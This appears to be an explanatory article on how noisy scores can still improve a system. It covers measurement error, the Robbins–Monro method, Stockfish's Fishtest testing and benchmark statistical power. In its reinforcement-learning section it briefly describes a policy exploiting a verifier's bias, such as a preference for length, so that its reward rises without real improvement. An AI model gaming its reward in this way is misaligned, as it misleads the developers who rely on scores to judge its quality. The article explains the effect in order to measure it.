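# Learning from very noisy scores: when a weak signal is enough to improve a model

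## Signal, noise and bias in a score

Most methods for improving a machine-learning system rely on scores. Someone measures how well the system does, changes it, measures again, and uses the scores to decide which changes to keep. The score may be the share of mathematics problems that a language model gets right, the result of a single chess game, or a user's thumbs-up. Many such scores depend mostly on luck. If two closely matched chess engines play a second game, for example, the loser of the first may well win. Scores this noisy can still steadily improve a system, for reasons mathematicians have roughly understood since 1951, but they can also steadily make it worse. The kind of error in the scores matters much more than its size.

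### What a score contains

Suppose a language model answers a question and a grader marks the answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score as a mean plus a random part that averages to zero. For present purposes the mean needs splitting once more, because it can itself be off. A grader who likes long answers gives them extra marks every time. So:

score = true quality + systematic error + noise

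The *signal* is the part of a score, or of a difference between two scores, that reflects true quality. *Noise* is random error that averages out over repeated independent measurements. *Systematic error*, or bias, depends on some property of what is being scored, such as the length of an answer, so it does not average out.

If an answer deserves 6 out of 10, but the grader adds a point for its length and also errs randomly, typically by about 2 points either way, one grading gives 7, give or take 2. The noise in an average of n independent gradings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the average of 10,000 gradings is 7, give or take 0.02, which is still a full point too high. The only general remedy for this bias, according to an introductory statistics textbook from Macmillan, is a better instrument.

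Which errors count as noise depends on what is repeated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the luck in a model's answers (the same model can answer the same question differently on different tries) from the luck in the choice of questions (the test could have contained other, equally good ones). Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both give identical answers on every rerun. Rerunning the test will always give the same scores, but the choice of questions alone moves such a score by about 5 either way, so the gap of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better. Stronger evidence would require fresh questions. If a developer uses the same test month after month to decide how to change a model, the luck in the choice of questions acts like a systematic error, because it shifts the results in the same direction each time.

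Rerunning the same questions reduces only the noise from the model's own randomness. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The model's randomness then accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the typical error), which is the most that reruns can remove. The other third comes from the choice of questions.

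### How many trials a small edge needs

The simplest score is a yes or a no. Its *edge*, δ, is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds chance, so a signal that is right 51% of the time has an edge of 0.01. How many trials does it take to detect an edge that small?

The answer depends on the *standard error*, the typical distance between an average measured on a sample and the true average. For a proportion p measured over n independent trials it is √(p(1−p)/n). Near one half, p(1−p) is about 1/4, and the standard error becomes 1/(2√n). For the edge to equal k standard errors we need δ = k/(2√n), which rearranges to

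n = k²/(4δ²)

| Edge δ | Signal right | Trials at k = 2 | Trials at k = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 100 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 10,000 | 19,600 |
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,960,000 |

By convention, a result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from chance. This threshold limits false alarms but does little to prevent misses. With 10,000 trials, a true 51% signal is 2 standard errors from chance, so the measured edge falls short of the threshold in nearly half of all attempts. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there. For 80% power, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from chance. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, uses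 2.8 for the same purpose.

Because the formula divides by the square of the edge, an edge ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. This rule applies well beyond coin flips. Miller derives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also divides by δ², the square of the difference to be detected. With plausible values for the other terms, a test with 80% power needs about 970 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points and about 8,700 to detect a difference of one point.

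These counts are for independent trials, but real test questions often come in related groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP tripled, so the test gives about as much information as a thousand independent questions. Such corrections are apparently not routine. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing in the same year found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that is right, an experimenter who plans by the reported error bars needs roughly three to six times as many trials as planned.

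### Why learning does not require detection

Training on a weak signal can work even with these numbers, because nobody needs to establish that each training step helped. A run that had to establish this with 80% power would make little progress.

Suppose each step improves the system by μ on average, with a random scatter of σ around that average. After t independent steps the accumulated gain is tμ. The accumulated noise is only σ√t, because random errors partly cancel. The gain overtakes the noise when tμ = σ√t, that is, after

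t = (σ/μ)² steps

If a walker takes one pace forward when a signal is right and one pace back when it is wrong, and the signal is right 51% of the time, the average gain is 0.02 paces per step, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The average total gain equals the standard deviation of the total after 2,500 steps. After 100 steps, the walker is 2 paces ahead on average, give or take 10, which is barely distinguishable from standing still. After 10,000 steps, the average lead is 200 paces, give or take 100, and the chance of being ahead is about 98%. After a million steps, it is 20,000 paces, give or take 1,000, even though no single step could be shown to be more than luck.

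The 10,000 here matches the figure in the table because the arithmetic is the same. Learning needs as much averaging as testing does, but the walker moves during the trials instead of waiting for them to finish. A tester who runs 10,000 trials ends with a fairly shaky verdict on one change.

Systematic error, unlike noise, stays the same size relative to the signal however long the walk is. An error of b per step adds up to tb after t steps, so it grows as fast as the signal. If b points the wrong way and exceeds μ, the walker drifts backwards, and more steps make it more certain that the walker ends up behind the start.

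Neural networks train in much this way. A training algorithm estimates the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters changes its error fastest) from a batch of examples, then takes a step that should reduce the error. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) write that the update from a small batch is "mostly noise", but that many such updates average out and move the network in the right direction. They define a noise scale, which is a version of (σ/μ)² for many dimensions. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across single examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

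Their analysis also shows that, with a batch of B examples, the best expected gain from one step is the noise-free gain divided by 1 + (noise scale)/B. A batch a hundred times smaller than the noise scale still achieves about 1% of the noise-free gain, provided that the step is also cut to about 1% of its best noise-free size. This works because the expected benefit of a step grows in proportion to its size, while the expected damage from noise grows with the square of its size. A small enough step should therefore help on average, however noisy the gradient is. If the step is more than twice the best size, the error may rise.

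McCandlish and colleagues concede that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games and Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. They also found that the noise scale grows as a model improves, so a batch size that works early in a run can be too small later.

### The Robbins–Monro conditions

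The idea of steering by noisy measurements is older than any of these systems. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, asked how an experimenter could find the setting at which some average response hits a target, when each experiment returns only a noisy observation of that average. Their procedure, the first of the methods now known as stochastic approximation, is to try a setting, see whether the response falls above or below the target, and move the setting a little to compensate:

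next setting = current setting + aₙ × (target − observed response)

where aₙ is the step size at the nth trial. One of their applications uses yes-or-no responses alone. Say a pharmacologist wants the dose to which half of all animals respond. Each animal gets one dose and either responds or does not. After a response the pharmacologist lowers the next dose slightly, and after a non-response raises it slightly. The doses converge on the right one, although no single animal reveals much about where it is.

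The proof requires that observations at each setting average out to the true response there, and that the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The step sizes must add up to infinity, or the procedure could stall before reaching a distant target. Their squares must add up to a finite number, or the accumulated noise would keep the procedure from settling. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both requirements. The theorem also assumes that the response curve rises through the target and that observations stay within bounds. It guarantees that the procedure reaches the target in the long run, but Robbins and Monro did not claim that their method was efficient.

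If the pharmacologist's assistant mistakes one in ten non-responding animals for a responder, the errors no longer meet the condition. The recorded response rate reaches 50% when the true rate is only about 44%, so the procedure settles on the dose that produces a 44% response rate. It converges as smoothly as before, and nothing in the record of doses would look wrong.

### Graded updates and accept-or-reject decisions

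The discussion so far concerns *graded updates*, in which each score moves the system a short distance and the final result averages over thousands of scores. Developers also use scores to make *accept-or-reject decisions*. They try a change, compare the scores before and after, and keep or discard the whole change based on that one comparison.

Suppose every candidate change makes a system either better or worse by the same amount d, and the standard error of one comparison is five times d. A developer who keeps whatever scores higher will keep 58% of the good changes and 42% of the harmful ones. If half of the candidates are good, the system gains 0.08d per candidate on average. But most ideas for improving a mature system probably do not improve it. If only one candidate in ten is good, the same rule loses 0.32d per candidate on average. If the developer instead keeps only changes that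 score significantly higher, they keep about 4% of the good changes and 1.5% of the harmful ones. Because harmful changes are nine times as common, the system still gets slightly worse. For this stricter rule to keep 80% of the good changes and practically none of the harmful ones, each comparison needs 196 times as many trials, which brings d up to 2.8 standard errors.

Statistical power matters a great deal for accept-or-reject decisions and much less for graded updates. A graded method also gets some use out of bad candidates, because it moves away from whatever scores below average, and the reverse of a small harmful change is usually helpful. A developer who accepts or rejects candidates faces the winner's curse as well, since the best-scoring of many candidates tends to score high partly by luck.

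### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system that acts or answers, by amounts that depend on how its outputs score. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it produces each possible answer with some probability. For each question, the policy produces several answers, say eight. A *verifier*, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each answer a score, called the reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If the verifier gives 1 to two of the eight answers and 0 to the rest, the average is 0.25, so the rewards of the two accepted answers differ from it by +0.75 and those of the other six by −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less so.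 When all eight rewards are equal, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Comparing answers within a group removes any grading error that all the answers share. If a verifier scores all eight answers too high by the same amount, subtracting the group's average cancels the excess. Errors that differ between answers remain, so if the verifier scores long answers too high, every update that compares a long answer with a short one pushes the model toward length, and those pushes add up. Random mistakes, where the verifier accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, mainly weaken the signal, by an amount given by Youden's J.

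A rising reward during training is poor evidence that the model is improving, because the reward also rises when the policy learns to exploit a systematic error. Researchers check true quality on a *held-out set* of items they never use for training or for choosing between versions. This check helps only if the grading of those items does not share the verifier's error.

They also repeat the run with a different *random seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the questions and the answers the policy samples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different scores, and a gain smaller than that spread may be luck. Wang cautions that repeating the run with new seeds on the same test questions doesn't measure the luck in which questions were chosen. With a held-out set of 500 questions and a model that gets about half of them right, that luck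 alone can shift the score by about two percentage points either way, so a run can make real progress for quite a while before a test of that size shows it.

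## Chess engines: accepting changes worth one or two rating points

Stockfish, a free chess engine, has improved since 2013 through very small changes that its developers accept or reject after testing. They run the tests on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed engine against the current version. The developers may keep a change even if the changed engine wins only one more game than it loses in every 270.

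### Fishtest and its record

A developer submits the new code with a short description. Volunteers' machines compile both versions, play batches of games and upload the results to a server. According to Stockfish's documentation, the server ends a test once the outcome is statistically significant. By the release of Stockfish 16 in June 2023, Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

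Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If a win counts 1 and a draw ½, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. The developers' announcements of the last four major releases, the latest of them from 2026, give these gains:

| Release | Opponent | Elo gain, up to | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | Stockfish 15 | 50 | 50 |
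| Stockfish 17 | Stockfish 16 | 46 | 96 |
| Stockfish 18 | Stockfish 17 | 46 | 142 |
| Stockfish 19 | Stockfish 18 | 44 | 186 |

A lead of 186 points would mean an expected score of about 74% against Stockfish 15. That total is generous, because it adds gains that the developers measured separately and reported as "up to" a given number of points. Not all the progress came from tiny changes. The Chess Programming Wiki describes a sharp jump in August 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. But new networks go through the same tests as every other change, so Fishtest also filtered ideas that came from elsewhere.

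Matches between two versions of one engine also tend to exaggerate the difference between them. In *Stockfish question*, Costalba, a co-founder of Stockfish, responded to a fellow programmer's example of a change that gains 30 points against the old version but only 5 against other engines. He called this a feature, because he wanted to tell good changes from bad ones and didn't much care about the exact rating. The number of games needed falls with the square of the effect, so a sixfold exaggeration would let a test use one thirty-sixth as many games, provided that changes which help against the old version also help against other engines.

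### What two points look like

A 2-point advantage means an expected score of 0.5029 per game, an edge of 0.0029. If half the games end in draws and the rest split evenly, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.35, rather than the 0.5 of a coin flip. For the edge to equal two standard errors, then, a test needs

n = (2 × 0.35 / 0.0029)² ≈ 60,000 games

A change worth 1 point needs about 240,000. At either count the test has only about 50% power.

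### The sequential probability ratio test

Suppose the developers want at most a 5% chance of accepting a change that adds no strength and at most a 5% chance of rejecting one that adds 2 Elo. If they fix the number of games in advance, they need about 163,000 games to test each change, even a clearly bad one.

The US Navy had a similar problem with ordnance trials during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Captain Schuyler objected to the Navy's fixed-length procedure, saying that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which method was better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed the theory behind the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

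The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change is worth 0 Elo (H0) or 2 Elo (H1). After each game, the server calculates the probability of the result under each hypothesis, divides the H1 probability by the H0 probability, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total called the log-likelihood ratio. If half of all games are draws, a win has a probability of 0.2529 under H1 and 0.25 under H0, so each win adds about 0.0114, while each loss subtracts about 0.0116. A draw is equally probable under both hypotheses and adds nothing. Because a loss subtracts slightly more than a win adds, the total for a change that wins exactly as often as it loses moves slowly toward rejection.

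The server accepts the change when the total reaches +2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), and rejects it when the total reaches −2.94. At the upper limit, the games so far are 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The two limits keep each kind of mistake to about 5%, even if someone checks the total after every game. A developer who instead ran an ordinary significance test after every game, and stopped at the first significant result, would accept far more than 5% of worthless changes.

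The test saves the most games when a change is clearly good or clearly bad. With these hypotheses, the usual approximation gives an average of about 80,000 games if the change is worth 0 or 2 Elo, half as many as a fixed-length test. If the change is worth −2 or +4 Elo, the average falls to about 30,000. The worst case is a change worth 1 Elo, midway between the hypotheses, which takes about 131,000 games on average. Individual tests can run much longer than the average because the rule doesn't cap their length.

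### Pairs of games and two speeds

The standard deviation of 0.35 assumes that games are independent, but Fishtest's are not, because the two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours. If the opening favours White, each version may well win its game as White, and the two results cancel. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* therefore describes a "pentanomial" model, which gives each pair of games one of five scores: 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points.

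*Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (Next Chess Move, 2026) reports a May 2026 test of a new network that shows how much scoring games in pairs helps. The new version won 38,739 games, lost 38,186 and drew 72,721, a gain of about 1.3 Elo. It won both games in only 119 of the 74,823 pairs, compared with about 5,000 expected if the games had been independent. Because pairs vary less than single games, the gain is 3.0 standard errors from zero when calculated from pairs, but only 2.0 when calculated from single games. Scoring by pairs therefore cuts the number of games needed by more than half, so at this level of noise a 2-point change needs about 28,000 games instead of 60,000.

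The choice of openings also affects the size of the signal. Two very strong engines starting from a balanced position nearly always draw, and a draw reveals little about which is stronger. According to a Lichess forum post, new versions of Stockfish defeat earlier ones when games start from intentionally biased openings.

A gain of one Elo point becomes easier or harder to detect as openings and draw rates change. For its hypotheses, Fishtest now uses *normalized Elo*, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the results, so the average length of a test depends only on the true normalized gain and the two hypotheses. In the May 2026 test, one ordinary Elo point equalled about two normalized points.

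A change normally has to pass two tests. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains that each engine gets 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move in the short test. In the long test, it gets 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move, so each game takes about six times as much computing. The short test discards most bad ideas using less computing. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the short test compares the hypotheses of 0 and 2 normalized Elo, and the long test compares 0.5 and 2.5. In ordinary Elo, the short test compares no gain with a gain of about one point.

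With hypotheses that close together, a test takes about 160,000 games on average, even when one of them is exactly true. Developers of weaker engines can still find larger improvements, so they use hypotheses of 0 and 10 points, which takes about 6,400 games.

The new network of May 2026 passed its short test after 32,000 games with an apparent gain of about 3.5 Elo, compared with 1.3 in the long test. Part of the difference may be real, since the value of a change can depend on how long the engine has to think. But a test that stops as soon as the score is high enough tends to stop after a run of lucky results, so the apparent gain is usually too high.

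Sometimes results at the two time controls conflict. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) covers a retuning of the engine's numerical settings that passed two tests at a very long time control and then measured 1.5 points worse, give or take 1.5, at the short one. The developers kept it. More short games would only have given a more precise measurement of the engine's strength at a time control they cared less about.

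### A test that would not finish

The SPRT can be surprisingly slow to accept a change that is almost certainly good. Blass, in *SPRT questions*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, asked about an old Fishtest run that had reached 233,707 games, with 38,339 wins, 37,483 losses and 157,885 draws. The surplus of 856 wins gives an average score of

0.5 + 856 / (2 × 233,707) = 0.50183

which corresponds to about 1.3 Elo. Two thirds of the games were draws, so the standard deviation per game was only 0.285 and the standard error of the average was 0.00059. The gain was therefore about 3.1 standard errors from zero. By the conventional standard for a test of fixed length, this is strong evidence of an improvement. Yet the log-likelihood ratio stood at 0.72, nowhere near 2.94.

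This is because the SPRT weighs two specific hypotheses against each other, rather than testing whether the change gains anything at all. The hypotheses here were gains of 0 and 4.5 points on an older scale called BayesElo. At that draw rate, 4.5 BayesElo equals about 2.4 ordinary Elo. The observed gain of 1.3 Elo lies almost halfway between 0 and 2.4, so the results fitted both hypotheses about equally badly.

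Simulations in the thread gave the following figures for this test:

| True gain (Elo) | Changes that pass | Average games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 35,203 |
| 1.25 | 53% | 57,315 |
| 2 | 87% | 44,203 |
| 3 | 99% | 25,580 |

A change worth 1.25 points is about equally likely to be accepted or rejected, and 1% of tests of such a change last longer than about 225,000 games. This test was still undecided after 279,297 games.

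Blass suggested that it might be better to accept the change, since a real loss of strength had become very unlikely. Another participant calculated that the same games would have passed if the upper hypothesis had been 3.8 BayesElo instead of 4.5. The user lucasart, who wrote the change, rejected that argument even though it favored him, because one cannot choose the hypotheses after seeing the results. He also doubted that further games would add much, since there were few openings and the engines would largely repeat themselves. Stopping and accepting would probably have been right in this case, but a project that allows exceptions for promising changes no longer has a 5% error rate. Following the strict rule here took more computing time and risked losing about one rating point.

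### How many accepted changes are real

A 5% error rate does not mean that 95% of accepted changes are good. The share depends on how many good ideas go into the tests. If a fraction π of all ideas are good, the test has power P, and a fraction α of the bad ideas pass, then

share of accepted changes that are real = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas are good and that 5% of the 900 bad ones pass the test, giving 45 false acceptances. If the test has 80% power, 80 good ideas also pass, so 80 of the 125 accepted changes, or 64%, are real improvements. With 20% power, only 20 good ideas pass, and the share falls to 20 of 65, or 31%. Low power reduces the share because fewer good ideas pass while the number of false acceptances stays the same.

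The assumption that one idea in ten is good falls within the range of estimates for Fishtest. In *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, Laskos estimated in 2015 that about 20% of the changes tested there over several weeks were good. Michel Van den Bergh, who wrote a simulator to check Fishtest's pair scoring, was more pessimistic in a 2020 discussion. He described the true values of submitted changes as roughly normally distributed, with a mean of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1. By that estimate, about 16% of changes help at all and about 2% are worth more than one point.

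Laskos also worked out which error rates would yield the most progress per game. If 10% of ideas are good, the best test accepts 1.4% of the bad ones and rejects 14% of the good ones. If 20% are good, the figures are 3.7% and 17%. The test is stricter about accepting bad ideas because they are far more common and can undo earlier gains, whereas rejecting a good idea just misses a chance to improve.

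Fishtest does much better than the 64% in the example because the 5% applies to changes worth exactly nothing, and harmful changes pass much less often. In a test of 0 against 2 Elo, a change that weakens the engine by 2 points passes about once in 7,000 attempts. Most false acceptances are therefore nearly neutral changes that clutter the code but barely weaken the engine.

The other reason is the second test. A worthless change has a 5% chance of passing at the short time control but only about a 1.2% chance at the long one, because that test's range starts at 0.5 instead of 0. If the two results are independent, a worthless change passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts. A change worth 2 normalized Elo, about one ordinary point, passes both about 77% of the time. If one idea in ten were that good and the rest were worthless, more than 99% of accepted changes would be real improvements.

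The same approximation applied to Van den Bergh's distribution suggests that about 4% of ideas would pass both tests, with an average true value of about 1.1 Elo. Forty such changes would add up to the 44 points of a major release. These figures assume that a change is worth the same at both speeds, that gains add up, and that nobody resubmits a failed idea. At least the last two assumptions have not always held for the project.

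### Protection against accumulated mistakes

The developers occasionally run a regression test, in which the current version plays an old release. In 2020 each test had 40,000 games at the long time control, so the standard error was at most about 1.2 Elo. That is too large to judge a single one-point change. But true gains accumulate, as they do for the walker with a 51% signal, so twenty such changes should add up to 20 points, which the test detects easily.

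Short-term stagnation is much harder to see, because a gain of two or three points between one regression test and the next may not stand out from their combined error. During one apparent lull, Blass proposed in *Stockfish no progress in 2month and half , why ?* that every accepted change be tested in another 40,000 games against the previous version. The result for one small change would be too noisy to show much, but the average over many changes would be an unbiased estimate of their average gain, because each new match would have a fixed length and could not end early on a lucky score.

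A regression test caught a real problem in January 2020. *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020) reports that the engine measured weaker after the developers merged five changes, each of which had passed as an improvement. The developers removed all five, and two more reversals followed soon afterwards.

The participants disagreed about the cause and did not settle the question in the thread. Deberger wondered whether small, separate improvements add up, as the project had assumed for years. Two changes that each help the current version can interfere with each other when combined, and testing them separately won't reveal this, however many games are played. lucasart blamed "pervasive p-hacking", that is, trying variants of an idea until one passes, and complained that the short test used at the time filtered out almost nothing. If he was right about the short test, the long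 test was doing nearly all the filtering, and the share of real changes would have been closer to the 64% or 31% in the simple example.

Repeated attempts are dangerous when a change has to pass only one test. If a developer submits twenty worthless variants, the chance that at least one passes a single test with a 5% error rate is 64%. With the two tests now used, it is about 1%. The project's rules also limit such attempts. Developers may test changes that narrowly failed in combination, but only two at a time, and each must be trivial, such as a different value for one constant.

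Simplifications of the code face easier tests, so some that weaken the engine are accepted. The hypotheses in these tests are −1.75 and +0.25 normalized Elo, so a simplification that loses about a third of an Elo point has roughly an even chance of passing each test and a one in four chance of passing both. The developers accept this risk to get simpler code, but they try to keep ordinary changes from being tested under the same rules. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) explains that one change was reversed because the merged code differed from the code in one of the tests cited for it, and had passed only under the lenient rules although it needed to pass under the strict ones.

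None of these procedures removes systematic error, for example when a volunteer's faulty computer favours one version in every game. The server therefore runs a chi-squared test to find machines whose results differ from the rest by more than chance would explain.

Testing Stockfish only against itself could introduce a subtler bias, since a change might exploit a weakness of the previous version that other engines don't share. Tournaments provide a check because Stockfish plays engines that weren't used to select its changes. While Stockfish 17 was in development, Stockfish won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship for the ninth time in a row.

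## Language-model benchmarks: choosing between training recipes a point apart

A language model's training recipe includes its data, its optimizer settings and much else. Developers can rarely afford to train the full-sized model with every recipe they are considering, so they usually train small models, score them on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), and pick the recipe that scores highest. The leading recipes are often only about a point apart. Stockfish's testers can keep playing games until their sequential test reaches a limit, but a benchmark often has fewer than a thousand questions.

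### What 500 questions can show

A model that answers 70% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. If a second model took a different test of the same size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, because chance affects both scores. When both models take the same test, much of this variation cancels, since an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the test, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10/500), or about 1.4 points.

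Detecting a true gain of 1 point with 80% power then takes

n = 2.8² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800 questions

With 500 questions, the power to detect a true 1-point gain is only about 11%. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only the questions that exactly one of the models got right. If there are 50 of these, the better model has to get roughly 32 of them right, against 18 for the other, for the difference to be significant. That is a gap of 2.8 points, so a significant result in favour of the better model overstates a true 1-point gain by a factor of at least 2.8. About one significant result in thirty favours the worse model.

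A developer who must pick one of two recipes doesn't necessarily need a statistically significant difference. If both cost the same and neither is the default, it makes sense to take the higher scorer, which will be the better recipe about three times in four if the true gap is 1 point. The same evidence is much too weak to justify replacing an established recipe when most of the alternatives are no better.

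### Getting more from the same questions

The methods in Miller (2024) are a good starting point for comparing models more precisely on a fixed test. The first is to compare the models question by question, as above. The more strongly the two models' scores correlate across questions, the more this reduces the variance of the difference between them. If both scores have the same standard error, a correlation of 0.5 halves that variance. In the 500-question example, the correlation is about 0.76.

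Miller illustrates the methods with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 problems. The standard errors of these differences are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.7 points, so only Galleon's lead is significant, although Dreadnought is ahead on two of the three tests. MGSM provides less information than 2,500 independent questions would, because it consists of 250 questions, each in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error of a score nearly doubled, making the test equivalent to about 700 independent questions.

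Sampling several answers to each question also helps. In another of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, takes less computation, but Miller advises against it. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At zero temperature, the model would get each question either always right or always wrong, which removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance from the choice of questions.

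Wang measured these kinds of noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one sampled answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. In the 500-question example, the standard error is then 2 points instead of 1.4, and detecting a 1-point gain would take about 16,500 questions. The assumption that two models differ on only 10% of questions is therefore optimistic unless the models are closely related or the developer averages several answers per question.

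Averaging helps so much because the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a gap between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant if the comparison is unpaired and uses one answer per question. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

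The gain can be larger still for two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, and 3.5 after Wang averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Five hundred questions can thus be enough to detect a small difference between closely related models, which are the kind usually compared when choosing a recipe.

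### Errors that more questions do not reduce

Many benchmarks have no answer key and use another language model as the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications of this kind, so the true standard errors were two to three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* attributes a lower figure, 40 to 60%, to the same study.

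The missing part comes mostly from the choice of judge. In an analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges and their interactions with questions and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. A judge's leniency is a systematic error, so adding questions only shrinks the interval around the wrong value. In Messing's simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches. On AILuminate, using three judges and three prompt wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost, while a design costing 120 times as much would reduce it by only another 5%.

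These figures probably overstate the problem for a developer choosing between recipes. General leniency cancels out when the same judge grades both models with the same prompt, but a preference for one recipe's style of answer does not. Messing acknowledges that the analysis leaves out this interaction between judge and model. The effect could be small or large, and measuring it requires grading the same answers with several judges.

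Prompt wording affects scores even without a judge. In Messing's data, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Two teams that test the same model with different prompts may well report scores a point apart.

### How many published gaps hold up

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined claims of improvement on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test items, they estimated that a new model had to be 1.02 points better than the best existing one for a comparison to have 80% power, but the published improvements averaged 0.57 points. On QQP, which has 390,965 items, 0.11 points would have been enough, and the average improvement was 0.36. Overall, they estimated that 46% of the published comparisons had adequate power and that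 about half would have been statistically significant.

More recent tests of models that act as software agents tend to have fewer tasks, because each one takes a long time to run. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Its published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of those tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing recalculated the intervals to include variation from the choice of tasks and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

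*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from 2024 and earlier. MMLU has 14,042 questions, far more than most benchmarks, but three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

The models in each of the three pairs may still differ. Each gap is more than two standard errors from zero, so it would pass an ordinary test, and a reader interested in only one pair would not need to correct for 36 pairs. Chandrahas also had to use an unpaired test, because only the average scores were public. If the top two models differed on 10% of the questions, a paired test would put their 0.8-point gap three standard errors from zero, and it would still be significant after the correction. Much of the uncertainty comes from publishing averages without the question-level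 results.

### Ranking recipes with small models

Even if we are sure that two small models differ, the difference is useful only if it also holds for large ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Signal and Noise*, using models of several sizes, from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters, that earlier researchers had trained on each of 25 collections of training text. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the small models ranked the two in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. They call the share of matching pairs *decision accuracy*, and guessing would give 50%.

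They wanted to predict from cheap measurements which benchmarks would do well, and defined two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints / average of those scores

This "signal" is just the spread between models, so it includes any consistent difference, even one unrelated to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

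Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the highest and lowest accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, differed by 1.7 points. To test whether variation between checkpoints indicates how much scores vary between training runs, the team trained 20 more models, ten with different initial weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between those runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore use a single run to roughly estimate how much a benchmark's scores would vary between runs.

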